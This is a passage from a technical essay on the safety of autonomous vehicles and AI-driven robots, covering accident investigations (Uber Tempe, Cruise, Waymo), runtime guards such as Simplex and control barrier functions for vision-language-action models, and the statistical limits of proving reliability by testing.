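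The plant had installed the pole as a safety device to stop the robot's arm from swinging too far. NIOSH's account doesn't attribute the death to a malfunction. The robot followed its program, and the pole was in its intended place. But the gap between them was so narrow that the robot could crush a person there whenever it turned. In Spera's terms, the moving robot and the fixed pole are u₁ and u₂, although the accident also required a person in the gap.

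The organisational decisions concerned how to keep people out. A safety rail enclosed two sides of the working area, and the operator apparently got past it despite training and warnings. The plant therefore depended on workers never taking a shortcut to remove the scrap that the process kept producing. NIOSH recommended gates that cut the power when opened, sensors to detect anyone inside, and barriers to keep people out of the gaps between robots and fixed posts.

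A more reliable robot would still have killed him. An additional component, such as a sensor that stopped the robot when someone entered, could have saved him, but engineers would have specified one only if they had considered the robot, the pole, the rail and the scrap together.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

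The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
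| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately still and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The wrong classifications were component errors, but they became so dangerous because of the next component, which predicted where objects would go. It based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the predictor treated the woman as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. The predictor worked only with stable classifications, which the classifier did not provide.

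A third part of the software decided how to brake. Uber was worried about false alarms, so if avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or a faster build-up of braking than 5 m/s³, the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to act, but it didn't alert her. If braking within those limits could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

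The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules raised the impact speed. When the system detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. It hit her at 39 mph. If the software had started braking at once but kept to its build-up limit of 5 m/s³, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph, because the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been about 23 mph. Removing the one-second delay, which has received much of the attention, would have achieved little unless the other limits had also changed.

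The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the two companies, both systems used radar on the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them. Much as in Spera's example, each braking system was acceptable alone, but the two could be hazardous together. Here the engineers knew about the interaction and prevented it by switching off one of the systems. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection that Uber's software did not fully replace.

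Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors. However, the British vehicle safety centre Thatcham Research also found that the standard car avoided the collision or slowed down considerably in a track test with a dummy.

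The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, partly to put more cars on the road. Its self-driving division had no safety department, and managers seldom checked the cabin videos that would have shown operators using phones.

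Uber's operator training supports Leveson particularly well, because it covered a hazard that the requirements for the software's predictor did not. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

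### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise described the fault in a recall report to the US road safety regulator, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated the crash and the company's response.

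The component error was that the car's software classified the collision as a side impact, although the car had run over a person in front of it. The software's normal response to a minor side impact was to move the car out of traffic, where a stationary car is less likely to cause a second crash. This safety function worked as intended, but it caused harm because it relied on the wrong classification and because nothing made the car wait until its software had confirmed that nobody was underneath.

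Standing still is usually safe for the warehouse robot, but a car in a traffic lane has to choose between stopping there and pulling over, and neither is completely safe. In this case the car was right to stop, but it then moved again. Better collision detection would have kept it in place, and so would a rule against moving after any contact with a person whose position was unknown. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

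In the recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet could drive millions of miles without revealing the problem, so good results for the whole system would not have been strong evidence that the problem was absent. A reviewer could have found it with less effort by asking when pulling over would be the wrong thing to do.

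Cruise's decisions after the injury made outside review harder. Its managers knew about the dragging the next morning but failed to tell regulators clearly. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal regulators.

### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo's case is less severe but includes the best record of a company reviewing its own system. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to NHTSA, Waymo listed 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when its driverless cars entered freeway construction zones.

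The first six incidents were in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again, and the Safety Board, a higher body, decided on a recall in June.

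Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. Not recognising the zone is a perception error, which better training might fix. If the car recognised the zone but drove through it to avoid another hazard, the fault is in how the software ranks two reasonable safety goals. Because Waymo wrote "and/or", outsiders can't tell how many of the seven entries had each cause.

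The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote staff better able to help. All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and that the DMV also cited an incident with highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that a car in the Highway 280 incident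 tried to pass officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states too.

The recall report predates the November incidents, so it can't establish whether the old faults remained after the update or a new fault led to the same hazard. Either explanation is a problem for the company's reviews. Its committee met promptly, examined how whole cars behaved on real roads, and twice used its authority to stop freeway driving. It still allowed the cars back onto freeways with a hazard it had specifically identified. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars have far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers, but a company can have a good average and still fail to control a specific hazard.

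### What the cases imply for each approach

These cases suggest that safe components are not enough to make a system safe. Investigators did not attribute the 1984 death or the Tempe crash to broken hardware, and the steel pole and the pull-over manoeuvre were both meant to prevent harm. Testing the pole's strength or how smoothly a car pulls over would have produced good results without revealing the danger.

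Better components might still have prevented some of the harm in the three road cases, which all involved perception errors or possible perception errors. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the car classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Some of the improvement came from changes in requirements, such as allowing for people who cross away from crosswalks, and some came from a component that worked better. In the Cruise case, a correct label for the collision would have been enough by itself to prevent some of the harm.

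Whether a fault counts as a component error or a faulty interaction also depends on the specification. If Uber had required the classifier to keep its labels stable, the changing labels would have been a component failure. Without that requirement, an investigator can call the same events an interaction between two parts that each did as specified. DNV similarly says that politics, law and the method of investigation can influence the choice of "root causes". After an accident, a determined analyst can nearly always describe it as an interaction, so these cases support Leveson's explanation less strongly than they first appear to. Four well-investigated cases also can't establish how common each kind of cause is.

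Her view is more useful as advice on where to look before an accident. In each case, asking a specific question about the whole system would have revealed the danger: whether a person could fit between the robot and the pole, what happened to an object's history when its label changed, or when a car should not pull over. This required someone who was responsible for more than one component and had enough authority to act on the answer, but it did not require advanced mathematics.

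Uber's braking systems show why that authority matters. Before the crash, Uber switched off one of the two systems partly because they conflicted. Afterward, its engineers moved their radar to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should have priority when both ordered emergency braking. Both systems were running together when testing resumed nine months after the woman's death.

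## Independent guards that override the AI

A runtime guard is a separate mechanism that monitors a vehicle or robot in operation and overrides the main controller when the machine is about to cross a limit. The emergency braking that Uber switched off before the Tempe crash is an example. A guard can be simple even if the AI is complex, so engineers have much less to prove about the guard than about the AI.

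### A monitor and a backup controller

Many guards follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. They wanted operators to be able to install new control software on a running machine without having to trust it. In the picking robot, one control cycle would go like this:

1. The high-performance controller, here the AI, proposes a command. Nobody has to prove anything about it.
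2. A simple controller that engineers have verified prepares its own command, here to brake and hold the arm still.
3. A monitor uses measurements of the robot and its surroundings to check whether the simple controller could still prevent harm if the AI stayed in charge until the next check.
4. If it could, a switch passes on the AI's command. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The third step is the difficult one, because a robot that has not yet broken a safety limit may already be unable to avoid breaking it. Suppose a robot drives at 1.5 m/s towards a stationary person and must stay 1 metre away from her. The monitor checks ten times a second, the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, and braking takes another 0.75 metres. The robot can travel 0.15 metres before the next check and another 0.15 before the brakes respond, so the switch has to act when the robot is 2.05 metres from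 her. At 1.8 metres the robot is still outside the 1-metre limit, but no controller can stop it before it crosses that limit.

Designers also need a rule for when to return control to the AI. If the AI regains control as soon as the robot stops, it may drive forward again at once, and the robot will lurch towards the person in short bursts. One remedy is to wait until the person is well outside the switching distance.

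The standards body ASTM International adopted this arrangement, which it calls run-time assurance, for aircraft in its standard F3269. The standard covered drones in 2017 and aircraft systems more generally from 2021. A developer who can't show at design time that a complex function is safe can instead put a monitor and a verified recovery function around it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that, before the present concern with AI, engineers developed very similar methods for using off-the-shelf software, and software of uncertain origin, in critical systems.

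### Adding AI to a system that is already safe

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology argue that developers put too much effort into proving that AI is safe when they could often design the system so that this proof isn't necessary. They consider two scenarios in which an operator wants to add AI to a plant or vehicle that already runs safely without it.

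In the first, the system has an independent safety function, such as the circuit that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operator adds the AI and a monitor without changing this function. In every control cycle, the monitor selects either the AI or the old control logic to run the process. The old control logic is there to keep the AI from triggering shutdowns too often. To argue that the upgraded system is safe, the operator only has to show that the AI and the monitor can't interfere with the safety function.

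In the second scenario there is no separate safety function, because the old control logic was itself what kept the system safe. The operator then has to prove three claims:

- The monitor detects when the system is outside defined bounds, and hands control to the old logic before the system becomes unsafe.
- The old logic can avoid an unsafe state when it receives control.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old logic to fail at this.

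The second claim is harder to justify than it looks, because the old logic's good record comes from situations that its own actions created. The AI might hand over control when the robot is halfway round a corner with its arm stretched over a shelf. Winther and Fredriksen prefer the first scenario but consider the second workable in many systems, depending on how quickly the process can become dangerous.

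With an independent safety function, they say, AI errors become a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. If the AI does something odd, the safety function stops the machine, and the operator loses production time. The AI could even keep learning during operation, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it works.

The AI's error rate still matters when an independent safety function can override it. Suppose the safety function fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the old control logic triggers the function once a month, the function fails when needed about once in 720,000 hours. If the AI triggers it once an hour, it fails about once in 1,000 hours, or every six weeks. The operator then needs either a much better safety function or a monitor that keeps demands low. If the operator relies on the monitor, the safety argument has to cover it too.

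The method also depends on being able to build a safety function without AI. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could stay in its lane by following a cable in the road, and avoid collisions using radar or laser sensors and simple rules. Bloomfield and Rushby are more doubtful, and cite self-driving cars as an example of a system that is hard to guard without learned perception. Their case seems stronger for public roads, since few have cables and a simple rule to brake for anything ahead would cause many false alarms. A warehouse operator, however, can put a cable in the floor and keep people out of some aisles.

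### Control barrier functions

A Simplex guard does not change the AI's commands until the last moment, when it takes over completely. A guard based on a control barrier function starts adjusting the commands earlier but makes smaller changes.

Engineers first define a number *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. If the robot must stay 1 metre from a person and its distance from her is *d*, they can use *h* = *d* − 1. They then limit how fast *h* may shrink, for example to half its current value per second:

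d*h*/d*t* ≥ −0.5*h*

| Distance from a standing person | *h* | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

The closer the robot gets, the slower it must go. If it starts 4 metres away and always approaches as fast as the rule allows, it is 2.1 metres away after two seconds and 1.02 metres away after ten, but it never reaches 1 metre. If something puts it inside the limit, say at 0.8 metres, *h* is negative and the rule makes the robot back away.

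In each control cycle, the guard looks for the permitted command *u* that is closest to the AI's command:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_AI‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −0.5*h*

Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the person, and the AI commands 1.2 m/s towards her and 0.3 m/s sideways. The guard reduces the speed towards her to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. At 4 metres, it would change neither.

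The factor has to be low enough for the robot's brakes. At 0.5, the robot never has to decelerate at more than 0.75 m/s², half of what its brakes can do. If the designers chose 3 instead, the formula would still appear to guarantee a safe distance, but the brakes couldn't slow the robot as quickly as the formula requires. The robot could keep its top speed of 1.5 m/s until it was 1.5 metres from the person. It would then need 0.75 metres to stop and would end up 0.75 metres away, closer than the limit allows.

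People also move. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot must already back away at 0.1 m/s when they are 4 metres apart, and at 1.1 m/s when they are 2 metres apart. If there is a shelf behind the robot, no command satisfies the rule. The guarantee therefore holds only if the robot starts in a safe state, the measurements are accurate, and some command always satisfies the rule.

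### AEGIS and its successors

AEGIS, the safety layer that *VLSA* introduced in December 2025, applies this method to vision-language-action models. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A second model locates that object in the camera image, and depth measurements give its position and shape. The program then encloses the object and the gripper in separate ellipsoids and uses the distance between them as *h*. Correcting a command takes about a third of a millisecond and requires no retraining.

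The developers tested AEGIS on a model called π0.5 in SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated tabletop runs with obstacles beside the target or across the arm's path. When the gripper could move but not rotate, AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 18.7 to 77.9 percent and the share of completed tasks from 50.9 to 68.1 percent. When the gripper could also rotate, collision-free runs rose from 17.1 to 68.9 percent and completed tasks from 57.8 to 67.5 percent. The robot completed more tasks with the guard because collisions often spoil them, for instance when a knocked-over carton covers the object the robot must pick up.

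Several successors appeared in 2026. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) corrects the model's planned path while the model is still generating it, so the arm starts to go around an obstacle several steps ahead. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) maps all occupied space and keeps the whole arm out of it. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) also protects the whole arm, and accounts for the shape of whatever the gripper is holding. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs without a collision, then the percentage of tasks completed.

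| Study | No guard | AEGIS | New guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | 18.7, 50.9 | 77.9, 68.1 | 82.8, 81.6 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 23.1, 49.1 | 73.0, 68.1 | 91.2, 55.5 |
| Zhen and colleagues | 21.3, 58.6 | 70.9, 62.3 | 97.4, 60.1 |

The studies counted collisions differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The guard by Zhen and colleagues has the best safety figure, and their tests show that this depends on protecting both the whole arm and the object it holds. With both protected, 97.4 percent of runs were safe, compared with 77.5 percent when the guard covered the whole arm but not the held object, and 68.4 percent when it covered only the gripper and the held object.

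English and colleagues report the highest task completion rate, with the largest gain on long tasks, where success rose from 44 to 77 percent. However, they took the obstacles' positions from the simulator. Their figures for AEGIS match those in *VLSA*, where AEGIS had to find the obstacles by camera, so some of the improvement may come from better information about where the obstacles were.

None of these results comes close to meeting an integrity level. Even with the best guard, the robot displaced something in 1 run in 38. By comparison, the scanner in the warehouse calculation fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and it works alongside a detector. Moving a milk carton by a centimetre is less serious than injuring someone, but nobody has shown that these guards would do better at protecting people.

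There is little evidence from real robots. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a guard on a small arm while someone carried a bottle or box across its path. With the guard, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs and completed its task in 11. Without the guard, it touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs and completed its task in 13. Wilkinson and colleagues showed a larger arm completing two tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, but did not report a collision rate for the real robot.

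Models still need such guards after safety training. *CarryOn* (2026) reports that a version of π0.5 trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations still broke a safety rule in 52.6 percent of runs on another benchmark. On a different model, the violation rate was 17.2 percent with the study's shield, compared with 42.0 percent with an adapted version of AEGIS. But a guard can only stop unsafe movements, not make the model better at its tasks, and the share of tasks completed without a violation rose only from 12.3 to 14.8 percent.

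### What the guard fails to detect

AEGIS comes with a mathematical proof that the gripper will never hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the program has chosen the right object and that the ellipsoid fully encloses it. *VLSA* attributes the remaining collisions mainly to failures of these assumptions, but also to parts of the arm outside the gripper's ellipsoid.

The guard in Agarwal's simulations had the same weakness. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name for the hazard, so the guard protected a different object. These errors hardly affected the average collision rate.

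A guard that needs learned perception may also fail together with the robot's AI, for example if both use the same camera. Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers of guards, in which the first may use some machine learning, a simpler or different system guards the first, and the last is conventional. In the warehouse, a learned guard could slow the arm when it recognises a hand. If it misses someone, the conventional laser scanner and stop circuit, which don't need to recognise anything, still limit the damage.

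*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested how accurate a guard's information must be by giving a guard an exact copy of the simulator. Before each movement, the guard simulated the AI's next half second of movement. If the simulated movement broke a safety rule, the guard simulated 15 alternatives from the same model and chose the best. If all of them were unsafe, it also tried two fallback movements, lifting the gripper straight up or lifting it away from the nearest object. On a set of long tasks with π0.5, the guard raised the share of safe runs from 70.5 to 94.0 percent.

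Bolla then added errors to the positions of objects. With a median error of 3.18 millimetres, the guard lost 70 percent of its benefit on one set of tasks and 34 percent on another. In these tasks, the robot must not push other objects by more than 5 millimetres. A guard that only has to keep an arm a metre from people could tolerate much larger errors.

Learned models were poor substitutes for the simulator. They could often tell dangerous situations from harmless ones, scoring up to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they scored only about 0.55 when ranking the possible movements in a single situation. A developer who tested such a model only on whether it recognises danger could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was ready to choose a movement to avoid that danger.

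The two fallback movements accounted for much of the guard's benefit. When the AI's first choice was unsafe, in more than 40 percent of cases none of 64 alternatives from the same model was safe. A simpler version of the guard, which went straight to the fallbacks without trying alternatives, came within 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points of the full version on the two sets of tasks. This supports the Simplex idea that a dependable backup matters more to a guard than better suggestions from the AI, although the simpler version still relied on the exact simulator to determine when to use a fallback.

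### Acting in time

A guard must respond in time to be useful. When Bolla's guard flagged the AI's first choice as unsafe, it took an average of 5 to 8 seconds to compute a response, while the robot carries out each movement in a quarter of a second. The guard works in a simulator that pauses for it, but on the computer used in the test it is too slow for a real robot.

Moving hazards make the time limit stricter. Agarwal's guard updated the hazard's position about four times a second, and the hazard moved at 5 centimetres a second, so it travelled just over 1 centimetre between updates. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 40 centimetres in the same interval. In one test where the hazard moved 30 centimetres, the robot disturbed it in 46 percent of runs without a guard and in 30 percent with a guard given only the hazard's starting position. Tracking the hazard reduced this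 to 22 percent. Exact data on the hazard's shape and motion would have reduced it to 18 percent, so better information alone would not have eliminated these disturbances.

Even with perfect tracking, a robot may be too slow to get away from an obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a fast obstacle may require the arm to move faster than its motors allow. Designers have to decide what the guard does when no command satisfies the rule. Agarwal's guard executes the AI's original command and records the event. That is reasonable for a research prototype, but on a robot near people it would remove the protection exactly when the robot is closest to harming someone. Designers of a wheeled robot would usually have it brake instead.

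### The cost of stopping

A guard's safety figures mean little unless we also know how it affects the robot's work. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the robot avoided the hazard but didn't finish its task in 21.9 percent of runs with a guard covering several parts of the arm, up from 1.5 percent without it. With the guard by Zhen and colleagues, this happened in 38 percent of all runs.

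Some of these failures happen because the AI tries to pick up objects that the guard won't let it touch. This was partly why the guard by Wilkinson and colleagues lowered the completion rate from 49.5 to 39.0 percent in one group of tasks. Other failures happen after the guard pushes the arm into a position that was rare in the AI's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the AI can't recover. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, added a planned route around the obstacle and back to the original path. Their method had more collision-free runs than AEGIS (69.1 versus 64.7 percent) and completed more tasks (65.0 versus 62.8 percent). These gains are small and come from only ten runs per task, so they may partly be chance.

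False alarms also reduce working time when a person has to restart the robot. If the picking robot stops needlessly six times an hour, and a worker takes two minutes each time to walk over, check the aisle and press the reset button, the robot loses a fifth of its working time. The site manager will then want a smaller stopping zone or a delay before each stop. Uber added a one-second delay before emergency braking because of the same worry about false alarms. Designers should therefore treat the false alarm rate as part of the safety case for a guard.

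### Robots that cannot simply stop

A guard that overrides the AI needs something safe to switch to. The picking robot has wheels, so cutting power to its motors and applying the brakes leaves it standing still. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls if a guard cuts the power.

An emergency stop button that cuts a humanoid robot's power creates a serious hazard, because the robot could fall on and injure people, including the person who pressed the button. A 70-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 600 joules if it falls flat, as much energy as it would have moving at 4.2 m/s. It can land on anyone within about its own height, in any direction, and the fall takes only about a second.

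A humanoid that halts on its feet, as Google DeepMind's did when a person came near, still depends on its sensors, computer, motors and battery to stay upright. It might be safer for the robot to crouch or sit down before its power is cut, but that takes several seconds, during which all of those parts must work. The simple controller in the Simplex design would then have to be a balance controller, which is far harder to verify than a brake.

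The rules can also conflict. Suppose someone bumps into the humanoid from behind, and it can stay upright only by stepping quickly towards a child in front of it. A barrier function that limits its speed near people would forbid the step, and the robot might fall on the child. Designers could avoid relying on the guard to resolve such a conflict in half a second by keeping people further away, supporting the robot with a frame or choosing a wheeled base. Standards for such robots are still developing.

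Guards can still make humanoids safer during normal walking. In *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026), a G1 humanoid followed spoken-style instructions through an indoor space. It collided in all 60 runs without the protective layer and in none of the 60 with it. The comparison favors the layer, which included route planning, because the unprotected robot had no other way to avoid obstacles. The layer also changes only where the robot walks, so it offers no protection if the robot loses power. Like walking humanoids, aircraft in flight can't safely just stop, so any backup has to keep them flying. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies barrier functions to an F-16 test jet.

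### A guard planned from the start or added late

AEGIS and its successors show that developers can add a guard to a finished model and prevent many collisions without retraining the model. The hardware is harder to add. For a single arm at a table, Wilkinson and colleagues used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. They also had to remove the arm from the measurements, because otherwise the guard would have treated it as an obstacle and steered the arm away from itself. Designers who plan the guard early can place sensors where the arm rarely blocks their view.

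The guard also needs enough control over the motors. The picking robot's stop circuit cuts their power directly, but a guard program between the AI and the motion controller can only request a slower movement, and it has to predict how the controller will carry out the request. Agarwal's guard uses the command sent to the gripper to calculate how the forearm will move, but the arm's controller can move the joints differently, so the calculation is only approximate.

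Early planning also helps the AI, because developers could train it with the guard switched on so that it learns to continue after a correction. *VLSA* recommends more training data from the unusual positions that a guard creates, and Agarwal suggests telling the model what the guard has changed. The guard by English and colleagues needs no new training, but it needs access to the model while the model is generating a movement, and a manufacturer who buys a closed model may not have that access.

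In the upgrades that Winther and Fredriksen describe, the AI is added to a system that already has sensors, a safety function and a controller that can run the whole process. Developers of a robot built around a vision-language-action model usually have no older controller that can pick boxes, so their backup can only stop the robot or move it out of the way.

A guard added late may still be worth having, but often only if the robot runs more slowly. Suppose a manufacturer adds a camera-based guard to the picking robot in the last week. From the only free mounting point, the guard detects people within 2 metres, and it takes half a second to start the brakes. To stop 1 metre from someone standing in the aisle, the robot has to stay below about 1.1 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. If people may also walk towards it at 1.6 m/s, the limit falls to about 0.12 m/s, and the robot would need more than a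 minute to travel 10 metres.

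## What testing the finished system can show

A manufacturer can test the finished picking robot, including its guard, by running it in a warehouse. This trial combines the real brakes, floor and workers, so it can reveal interactions that nobody listed. But a few months without hitting anyone would not show that the robot meets its safety goal, because the goal allows so few collisions that even a robot a hundred times worse would usually get the same result.

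### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of a strike in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the robot gets through *n* of them without a strike with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became surprising, which by convention means less than 5 percent likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. The same rule works for rates, with hours in place of trials. Applied to the warehouse goal and the shares that the designers gave the detector and the scanner, it gives:

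| Claim | Limit | Clean test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole robot | 10⁻⁶ strikes per hour | 3 million hours |
| Detector without a scanner | 5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per encounter | 6 million encounters |
| Detector with a scanner | 5 × 10⁻⁴ misses per encounter | 6,000 encounters |
| Scanner stop | 10⁻³ failures per demand | 3,000 demands |

One robot running day and night would need about 340 years to collect 3 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 would need about four months, but all 1,000 would be working among people before anyone knew whether they met the goal. The detector's 6,000 encounters are manageable, since they would take 100 hours at one staged encounter a minute.

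Passing is harder than it looks from the table, because the test allows no misses. A detector with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 6,000 encounters without a miss, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 percent chance. Testers can allow one miss if they plan a longer test of about 9,500 encounters. They have to fix the length beforehand, because extending the test after every miss would make them more likely to pass a bad detector.

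The encounters must also be independent and representative. If 30 employees each walk past the robot 200 times in the same clothes, those 6,000 encounters may provide little more evidence than 30 would. If nobody kneels during the test, a detector that misses every kneeling worker can still get a perfect score. If one in 100 real encounters involves kneeling, that detector's miss rate in use would be at least 20 times the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby add that something must judge every test result correctly, and that nothing in the system may change as it runs, for example because data slowly accumulates. They consider these conditions very demanding even for a target of one failure in 1,000.

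### How much a clean record proves

Two papers from 1993 show where testing stops being practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer system that is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. Seeing a failure would take more than a million years, on average, when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

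Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli analyzed an experimental program whose first six bug fixes cut its failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. They calculated that, if the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked instead what a clean record should lead a rational observer to expect. For an observer who knows nothing else about a system that has run for *t* hours without failing, they give:

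P(no failure in the next *s* hours) = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

If we know only that a system has run for a certain time without failure, it has an even chance of running that long again without failure. A robot that has run for 3,000 hours without failure has a 0.3 percent chance of lasting another million. Littlewood and Strigini concede that observers usually know something else about the system, but they show that a claim of much longer operation then rests mostly on that other knowledge. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a million must practically have believed that claim before testing began.

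Bloomfield and Rushby describe a newer calculation that lets assessors predict more from the same clean record. If they are already 95 percent confident that a system contains no faults, then *n* clean hours make another 10*n* likely. A manufacturer could start with a few robots, use their clean record to justify a larger fleet, and repeat the process. The first customers bear more risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage. But the initial confidence has to come from understanding the design. Engineers can reach that confidence for a stop circuit, but nobody can yet inspect a person detector closely enough to do the same.

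A software update weakens the record further. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so a tester who wants to rely on the old hours must be confident that the fix added no new fault. They see no way to gain that confidence except to run the new version for a long time. If the manufacturer retrains the robot's models every month, a fleet of 1,000 robots collects 730,000 hours per version, which supports a bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ strikes per hour, four times the goal. By the time the fleet has collected those hours, the next version is replacing the one they apply to.

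Some of the old evidence still applies after an update. The brakes and the scanner haven't changed, and developers can test the new detector on images from earlier encounters if they kept those images out of its training. They can't test a new model for moving the arm this way, because different movements would have produced different images. Refusing all updates would still be a poor choice. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

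### Redundancy in place of testing

Engineers usually avoid tests this large by combining two channels, each with a target modest enough to test. In the warehouse, they can test the detector over 6,000 encounters and the scanner over 3,000 demands, instead of testing both together over 6 million encounters. This reduction comes entirely from multiplying the two failure probabilities, which is valid only if the channels fail independently.

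Butler and Finelli calculated how much depends on that assumption. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. The voted system fails about 10⁻⁸ times an hour if the programs fail independently, but the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² if they don't.

Testing also can't settle whether the programs fail independently. In another example, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and failures coincide once in 10 million hours. That is hundreds of times more often than if the failures were independent, yet testers could run the programs for a century and most likely never see them fail together.

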